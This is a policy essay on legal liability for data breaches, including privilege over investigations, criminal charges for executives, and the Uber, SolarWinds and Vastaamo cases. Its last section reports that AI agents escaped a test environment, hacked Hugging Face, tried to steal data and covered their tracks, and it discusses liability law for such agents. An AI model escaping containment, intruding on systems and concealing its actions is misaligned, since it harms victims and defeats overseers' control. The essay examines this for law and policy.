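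Investigators said that keeping their findings out of writing to protect legal privilege hurts security. A technician who needs to block 7,000 internet addresses cannot take them down over the phone, and an IT director cannot use an unwritten recommendation to win a bigger budget. If the lawyers bring in a new firm of investigators to strengthen the claim of privilege, that firm has to learn the network while the attacker may still be inside. Some lawyers replied that spoken advice is enough and that many recommendations are sales pitches. The interviews cannot establish how much security suffers, and Woods and colleagues doubted that the participants could isolate the effect. But insurers and regulators plainly lose information, and most incidents never lead to a lawsuit, so firms often don't need the protection that this secrecy gives them.

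Lawyers still advise companies on keeping investigations of cyber incidents privileged. In *Cyber Incident Response* (June 2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig suggests a three-party agreement between the company, its lawyers and the investigators to help preserve privilege.

Australian courts have been sceptical of claims that legal privilege protects reports on a breach. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Medibank Private Limited v McClure* (2026), Medibank tried to keep three Deloitte reports from its customers' lawyers. The engagement letter said that Deloitte's dominant purpose was to help the company's solicitors. But Medibank had told the public that the review would help it learn from the attack, and that it would share the key outcomes where appropriate. A judge weighed those statements with the other evidence and found that legal advice was not the dominant purpose. The appeal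 judges refused to reopen the question. Optus also lost an appeal over a Deloitte report on its own breach, according to iTnews' *Optus loses bid to hide Deloitte report on data breach*. These rulings give victims evidence, but cautious lawyers might now advise companies not to promise publicly that they will learn from a breach.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting investigation documents whether or not a lawyer was involved and, in return, requiring firms to disclose specific evidence and analysis about the attack. Investigators could then write freely while victims still got the facts. But a narrow list of required facts would give careless firms more secrecy than they have now. Woods and colleagues also suggest public investigations like those that follow plane crashes. The United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board that did something similar from 2022 until the government dismissed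 its members in January 2025.

### Compliance instead of security

Industry representatives told The Record that firms would respond to liability by spending time on compliance. Firms will do this if documents protect them better than security does. Suppose that, under a negligence rule, the data holder could buy a certificate for $200,000 a year that courts accepted as proof of reasonable care. It would buy the certificate instead of the $600,000 programme, and its yearly chance of a leak would stay at 4 percent. Including everyone's losses, the total cost would be $2.2 million a year, compared with $1.6 million under the programme.

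No study seems to have measured how firms divide their effort between security and paperwork. Interviews with breach lawyers support the industry's claim that liability diverts effort from security, since investigators spent days on the wording of reports instead of on repairs. Studies of the GDPR suggest otherwise. The law created plenty of paperwork, yet security hiring rose in Britain and hacking incidents fell at American firms that had to obey it, and paperwork alone would not have caused that fall. Firms without liability can also misdirect their spending, as the British banks did.

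The industry's claim is therefore plausible for badly designed rules but unproven as a general objection. The remedy is to give legal credit, including under safe harbours, for security that someone has tested. An auditor reading the clinic's patching policy in May might have found nothing wrong, but a scan of its servers would have found the missing patch in an afternoon.

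## Should executives face criminal charges for negligent data leaks?

The main reason for adding criminal charges to fines is that a firm can insure against damages or go bankrupt before it pays them, but neither insurance nor bankruptcy can spare an executive a prison sentence.

When a regulator fines a company, the shareholders bear the cost. Equifax paid at least $575 million for its leak, while the chief executive who left soon after it became public kept pension benefits of about $18 million. Two Equifax employees pleaded guilty to insider trading on news of the breach, but nobody faced charges for failing to patch the software. Executives who are sued personally rarely pay much. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, lets a company reimburse officers who acted in good faith, and insurers sell policies that cover their legal costs and settlements. Even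 without that protection, an executive with $2 million could pay only a small part of a $50 million harm.

Suppose the chief executive of the data holder in the earlier examples expects to stay for four years and receives 5 percent of whatever the firm saves as a bonus. Skipping the security programme, which costs $600,000 a year, earns the executive $120,000 over that time but raises the chance of a leak from about 8 percent to 15 percent. If a leak would cost the executive a job and reputation worth $1 million, the added risk amounts to an expected loss of about $73,000. This is less than the bonus, so the executive skips the programme, although the owners, who would have to pay the $50 million cost of a leak, want it. A further penalty that the executive dreaded as much as losing $650,000 would reverse the decision, if it followed every leak.

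Owners who want a security programme could get the same result as the threat of prison by taking back managers' bonuses after a leak. Prison is harder to replace when the owners don't want the programme either, because the firm could never pay for the harm a leak would cause. Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company whose patient records criminals stole, went bankrupt, and Privacy Laws & Business' *Finland* described it as unlikely that the company would pay its fine or that victims would receive much. Higher fines don't deter shareholders with nothing left to lose, but a manager of the same firm still cares about going to prison.

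A fine transfers money to someone who can use it, while a prison term costs the state money and compensates nobody. The case for imprisoning executives is therefore strongest where fines have already failed.

### Convicting an officer who did not know

American courts already convict executives of some crimes without proof that they knew of the violation. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, as Schwee describes it in *Red Sky at Morning*, a prosecutor must show that the officer could influence the company's policies or activities, held a position connected to the violation, and facilitated it through action or inaction. The connection can be a failure to act on a warning the officer received or should have received.

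The doctrine grew out of laws that protect the public from dangerous goods. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), the Supreme Court held that people who sold narcotics illegally could be guilty even if they did not know what the drugs were, because requiring proof of knowledge would have obstructed the law's purpose. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), it upheld the conviction of the president of a company that repackaged drugs bought from manufacturers, although the jury had failed to agree on whether the company itself was guilty.

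John Park, who ran a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, had told subordinates to deal with rats in a Baltimore food warehouse. They didn't, and a jury convicted him. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1975, but said that an officer "powerless" to prevent the violation could raise that as a defence. Park was fined $250. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two egg producers, a father and son, whose eggs had spread salmonella, although prosecutors had not shown that either man knew about the contamination.

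Schwee argued in 2020 that data breaches were on course to trigger the responsible corporate officer doctrine in health care. But the doctrine only extends responsibility for existing offences that require no guilty knowledge. HIPAA's criminal section punishes people who *knowingly* obtain or disclose health records in breach of its rules, so it does not cover a clinic director who merely leaves a server unpatched. Congress would first have to make weak security itself a crime.

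If the doctrine applied to data leaks, the director of the invented clinic would be guilty over the unpatched file-transfer program even without having heard of the patch, provided the director had the authority to get it installed. That result is defensible, because the director could have prevented the theft at lower cost than anyone else. Conviction is harder to defend for the timing flaw, which two teams of testers had missed. A warehouse manager can see rats, and keeping them out is largely a matter of effort, but attackers sometimes get into well-run systems. Even the data holder that buys the right amount of security has a leak about once every fifty years. Under the strict version of the doctrine, its officer could avoid conviction only if a jury accepted the defence of powerlessness. Legislators would need at least to replace strict liability with a negligence standard, as Schwee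 recommends.

### What the executive must have known

Most proposals require more than this doctrine does. The table shows how four rules would apply to the director of a hospital chain after thieves used a flaw for which a patch was available. The chain is large enough for all four rules to cover it. The first row assumes that Congress has made weak security a crime.

| Rule | Director never heard of the patch | Director refused the technician's request for help | Director signed a report stating that the patch was in place, knowing it was not |
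|---|---|---|---|
| Officer doctrine | Guilty, unless powerless | Guilty | Guilty |
| Negligence | Guilty if a reasonable director would have known | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| Recklessness | Not guilty | Guilty if the director understood the danger | Guilty if the director understood the danger |
| Knowing false certification | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |

Senator Elizabeth Warren's Corporate Executive Accountability Act of 2019 would have made it a crime for an executive of a company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to negligently permit or fail to prevent certain violations of the law. These included violations of civil law that affected the personal data of at least 1 percent of the population of the country or of any state, which in Wyoming is fewer than 6,000 people. The maximum sentence would have been one year in prison, or three years for a repeat offence.

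If executives could be charged only after a court found the company liable or the company settled with a regulator, whoever decides whether to settle would have a strong personal reason to refuse. Equifax settled less than two years after its leak became public, and victims would have waited longer for compensation if settling had exposed its managers to prosecution.

The revenue threshold fits poorly with the economic argument. Billion-dollar companies can usually pay larger fines, so larger fines would work on them, while National Public Data, a tiny background-check company, would have been exempt. The best defence of the threshold is that ownership and management are most separate in large companies. At National Public Data, the same person owned and managed the business and stood to lose it, though it was worth very little compared with the harm.

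Senator Ron Wyden's draft Consumer Data Protection Act of 2018 would have punished executives for lying about data protection rather than for carelessness. Large data holders would have sent the FTC an annual report on their data protection, certified by the chief executive, the privacy chief and the security chief. An executive who certified a report knowing that it did not meet the requirements could have faced up to 10 years in prison, and one who did so intentionally up to 20. The reporting duty covered companies with at least $1 billion in revenue and data on more than 1 million people. It also covered any company with data on more than 50 million people, so National Public Data's owner would have had to certify a report.

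The prison terms match those for false certification of company accounts in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Executives who must sign have a reason to question their staff, and they cannot later claim that nobody told them. But it is hard to prove what top executives knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the 2002 law, was acquitted even though several of his former finance chiefs testified against him. Wyden's draft would also have spared from prison an executive who truthfully reported poor security and did nothing about it, although the FTC would have had the admission in writing. Congress passed neither bill.

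### Uber and SolarWinds

The best-known American prosecution of a security chief was for concealing a breach. In November 2016 Joe Sullivan, Uber's head of security, learned that two hackers had copied data on 57 million riders and drivers. Ten days earlier he had testified to the FTC, which was investigating an older breach at the company. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The hackers went on to break into other technology companies. Uber did not tell the FTC or the public about the theft until a year later, under a new chief executive.

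In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of actively concealing a felony. Prosecutors sought 15 months in prison, but the judge imposed three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. An appeals court rejected this argument and upheld the convictions in March 2025. The charges did not depend on whether Uber's security had been careless, and the payment and false agreements would have been just as criminal if its defences had been excellent.

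The case against SolarWinds and Timothy Brown, its security chief, was civil and came closer to punishing poor security. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued both in October 2023, alleging that they had publicly claimed strong access controls and password practices while engineers described serious weaknesses internally. In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the case but let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website was fraudulent. The SEC dropped the case against both defendants in November 2025 and gave up the right to bring it again, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. Brown never faced prison in the case, but he spent two years defending himself against a possible personal fine and a ban from running public companies.

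### The therapy company's chief executive

Finland prosecuted Vastaamo's chief executive for weak security. The company's patient database, which included therapy notes, was exposed to the internet from November 2017 to March 2019 (Hård af Segerstad, *From GDPR Compliance Failure to Criminal Offence*, 2026). Aleksanteri Kivimäki broke in and downloaded it in November 2018. He later published records on about 33,000 people, and victims received threats that their records would be spread unless they paid (Kaleva, *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu*, 2026). In March 2019 an attacker deleted the database and left a ransom message, and the company did not notify the data protection authority.

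Prosecutors charged Ville Tapio, the former chief executive, under a section of Finland's criminal code that punishes breaches of the GDPR's rules on the security of processing. They alleged intent or gross negligence, according to Arthur Cox's *Criminal Sanction for Data Protection Issues*. In 2023 the district court gave Tapio a three-month suspended sentence because the company had stored patients' details and visit notes in readable form without adequate encryption, the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset reported. Tapio had denied the charge.

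On 18 December 2025 the Helsinki Court of Appeal acquitted Tapio because it found no clear legal duty that he had breached. It accepted that he had taken an active part in organising the company's IT and supervised its IT staff, and it found faults in the firewall and in the management of administrator passwords. But the GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk" and mentions encryption and pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, only as examples. Finnish health law at the time required neither for patient data. The court treated prompt security updates only as good practice. Failing to report the breach was not a crime under this section of the law either, because the section covers only the security of processing.

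The prosecution had until 16 February 2026 to ask the Supreme Court for leave to appeal. Hård af Segerstad, a lawyer writing before that date, argued that under the judgment, the flexibility that lets the GDPR suit both a bakery and a hospital also makes it too vague to support a criminal conviction. If Vastaamo's failures were not enough, it is hard to imagine which would be, unless legislators say which measures are compulsory. Finland's new Cybersecurity Act would probably not have helped, because the criminal section does not refer to it and the Act's duties are also quite general.

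Legislators could fix this without a detailed code for every industry. The MITRE test described earlier, which covers flaws that an unskilled attacker could find within minutes, is close to what a criminal law needs. A short list might forbid storing medical records on a server that strangers can reach from the internet without a working password. Such a rule would rarely need updating, though it would catch only the worst failures. Hospitals with ordinary faults, such as an update two months late, could still face fines and damages, which the judgment did not affect.

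The attacker, Kivimäki, fared worse in court than the chief executive. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal raised his sentence to six years and eleven months, and in July the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal. He had been free while awaiting that decision. The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* reported that police issued the notice on the day of the refusal. His lawyer thought he was abroad.

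### South Korea gave up its criminal penalty

South Korea avoided part of the Finnish problem by defining the offence explicitly. Under its Personal Information Protection Act, anyone who failed to take the required security measures, and so suffered a leak, faced up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won (about $15,000). Regulations set out the required measures in detail.

Courts have convicted people for negligent data leaks. In January 2020, a Seoul court fined the travel agency Hana Tour and its data protection manager 10 million won each (then about $8,600) over a 2017 leak of about 465,000 customers' data. The fine is small for a travel company. The penalty is serious for the manager, who gets a criminal record, but a data protection manager usually depends on someone else for funding.

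A revision that took effect in September 2023 repealed the offence. The government presented the change as a move from criminal to economic sanctions, and the same revision based company fines on total sales, excluding sales unrelated to the violation. This rule led to the fines against SK Telecom and Coupang described earlier. Both companies had large leaks after the repeal, but this is weak evidence against it because Korean companies also had large leaks while the offence was in force. No study seems to have compared the two periods. Still, Korea's choice shows that a government with experience of prosecuting security failures came to prefer large company fines.

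### Who takes the blame

Security managers object that they would go to prison for decisions made by the people who control the budget. The record partly supports them. Brown was the only person the SEC sued along with SolarWinds. At Sullivan's sentencing, the judge questioned why prosecutors had not charged Travis Kalanick, who was Uber's chief executive at the time of the payment and knew about it. Security chiefs are exposed because prosecutors rely on documents, most of which the security chief writes.

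The powerlessness defence from Park's case helps a security chief who asked for the $600,000 programme and was refused. It helps less if the chief never asked, perhaps because it was obvious the answer would be no. A better rule would base criminal liability on control over spending, as Warren's bill roughly did by covering executive officers. A law could also require anyone who refuses a security request at a firm with sensitive data to do so in writing, which would create evidence against the person who refused. Some executives would then tell their staff not to make requests, as some lawyers tell investigators not to write reports, so the law would have to treat a conspicuous lack of requests as suspicious.

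Hindsight is a more serious objection, because a leak makes every earlier decision look worse. Suppose half of 1,000 firms like the data holder have the security programme. In an average year, 10 of the careful firms and 20 of the careless ones suffer a leak, so a third of the executives under investigation did nothing wrong. If juries convict nine in ten of the careless and one in ten of the careful, one convicted executive in 19 is innocent. Civil courts can tolerate that error rate because insurance spreads the loss, but it is hard to accept when the penalty is prison. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which would reduce the errors but also let many careless executives go, because there is so little evidence about what security a careful firm needs.

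### Silence, and who would take the job

Criminal liability for the leak itself could also make concealment more attractive. As with fines, the penalty for hiding a leak must rise with the penalty for having one. The problem is worse with prison because the person who decides whether to report may be the one who would go to jail. Suppose reporting a leak brings a 10 percent chance of a year in prison, an average of 1.2 months. If 20 percent of hidden leaks come out, an executive caught hiding one must expect more than six months in prison for silence to be the worse choice, whereas Sullivan received no prison time for his cover-up.

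German law gives people who report a breach some protection from prosecution. Prosecutors may not use a breach notification in a criminal case against the person who made it unless that person consents, though they can still build a case from other evidence. Legislators could go further and give executives immunity for negligence if they report within days. A careless executive who reported promptly would then escape prison, but that is acceptable if early warnings let patients and customers protect themselves.

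People might also refuse to run security if it could put them in prison, but the fear looks larger than the risk. At a firm with the security programme, the yearly chance of a leak is 2 percent. If prosecutors charged and convicted someone after one leak in 20, the yearly chance of prison would be one in a thousand. An executive who would pay $5 million to avoid prison should accept the job for an extra $5,000 a year. Food and drug companies have found managers under a stricter rule since 1943. The extra pay would be higher at a careless firm, so good candidates would ask about its security before joining, and a board that couldn't hire a security chief would have to ask why. Small clinics would suffer most, because they struggle to hire anyone, and the threat of prison might leave them without a security chief.

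### Is carelessness a crime?

Criminal law usually punishes people who chose to do wrong. Schwee quotes the legal scholar Francis Sayre, who warned in 1933 that heavy punishment for someone morally innocent would outrage the community so much that the law could not be enforced. Negligent people are not entirely innocent, and courts do imprison people whose gross carelessness kills someone. But those defendants usually failed at a task they were doing themselves, such as driving, while an executive who neglects security may have failed to ask the right question at a budget meeting.

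Recklessness is a better dividing line. A director who knew that strangers could reach the therapy notes and left them exposed to save money made a choice that most people would call wrong. This standard also avoids most of the hindsight problem, because the jury has to ask what the director knew before the leak. But it gives directors a reason to stay ignorant. American courts already treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge in some cases, and a duty like Wyden's to certify a yearly report would make ignorance harder to maintain.

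Regulators can also act against individuals without criminal law. After a breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, exposed about 2.5 million people's data, the FTC issued an order that bound the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, as well as the company. For ten years, if Rellas becomes the majority owner, the chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security at another firm that holds data on more than 25,000 people, that firm must run a security programme. Hård af Segerstad notes that Finland's new law lets regulators restrict people from senior management after repeated serious failures. Such a ban threatens a manager's career, cannot be covered by insurance, works even if the firm is bankrupt, and does much less damage than prison when the regulator is wrong. If the law had existed then, regulators could also have used a ban against Tapio without stretching a criminal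 provision.

### When the intruder is an AI agent

A new question arises when the intruder is software acting on its own. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, had broken into other organisations' computers. In the best-known case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment, attacked the AI company Hugging Face, tried to steal data and covered their tracks, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

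The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits such cases badly. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no human at the company had told the agents to break in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced by "OpenAI employee". In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson (2026) that he would not bring charges under the law as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, took the opposite view, arguing that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this, and that after several incidents a repeat looks knowing.

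Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had introduced it, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later that they had announced plans to. The bill would amend the hacking law to make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable. According to 葉, operators would be liable if they know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking, and developers if they knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute. Murphy said that executives might go to jail.

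"Should have known" and "reasonable safeguards" describe negligence. A few days earlier, Hawley had instead described the plan as liability for AI firms that design *recklessly* and users who deploy recklessly, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The difference matters to an executive facing prison because a reckless developer knew of the danger and went ahead anyway, while a negligent one may have believed that its test environment was secure.

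The knowledge requirement will soon make no difference to verdicts. If Kajunju is right, every leading developer should already know that its agents can hack, so a conviction would depend entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Experts disagree about which safeguards are reasonable as much as they disagree about ordinary security, and they have less experience to draw on. The Helsinki court refused to convict on a standard of that kind. American courts accept vaguer criminal laws, but a developer would have the same complaint as Tapio, that nobody had said in advance which safeguards the law required. Developers that let anyone download their models would face particular uncertainty, because users can remove the safeguards.

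The bill concerns AI agents that break into systems, while the rest of this debate concerns failures to keep intruders out. If an AI agent had stolen the clinic's records in June, the bill would hold the agent's developer and operator responsible for the intrusion, but not the clinic that left its server unpatched or the vendor that wrote the faulty login page. Because the developer built the agent that broke in, it would lose one of the main defences in data breach cases, that an independent criminal caused the loss. Victims need not have trusted the developer with anything, and the harm covered includes damage to systems as well as leaked data. Hawley's examples were a crashed hospital emergency room and a bank that shuts down.

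The hacking law has let victims sue intruders since 1994, but a sentence that Congress added in 2001 expressly rules out suits for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. A developer sued over missing safeguards would cite that sentence, so the civil half of the bill will achieve little unless it overrides it.

A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay for harm even when they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ohm recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths, and a right for victims to sue developers and deployers. The Trump administration argues that existing liability law is enough, but Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston told Bloomberg that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being legally responsible.

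Strict financial liability is easier to defend here than for data leaks. The developer decides how capable the agent is, how well the test environment contains it and whether to run it at all, while the victims have no control over any of this. The largest developers can also pay for a good deal of harm. For prison sentences, Hawley's word, "reckless", is a better standard than the bill's reported wording. A developer that kept running agents with the same containment after a first escape would meet that standard, and a court wouldn't have to decide what counts as a reasonable safeguard.
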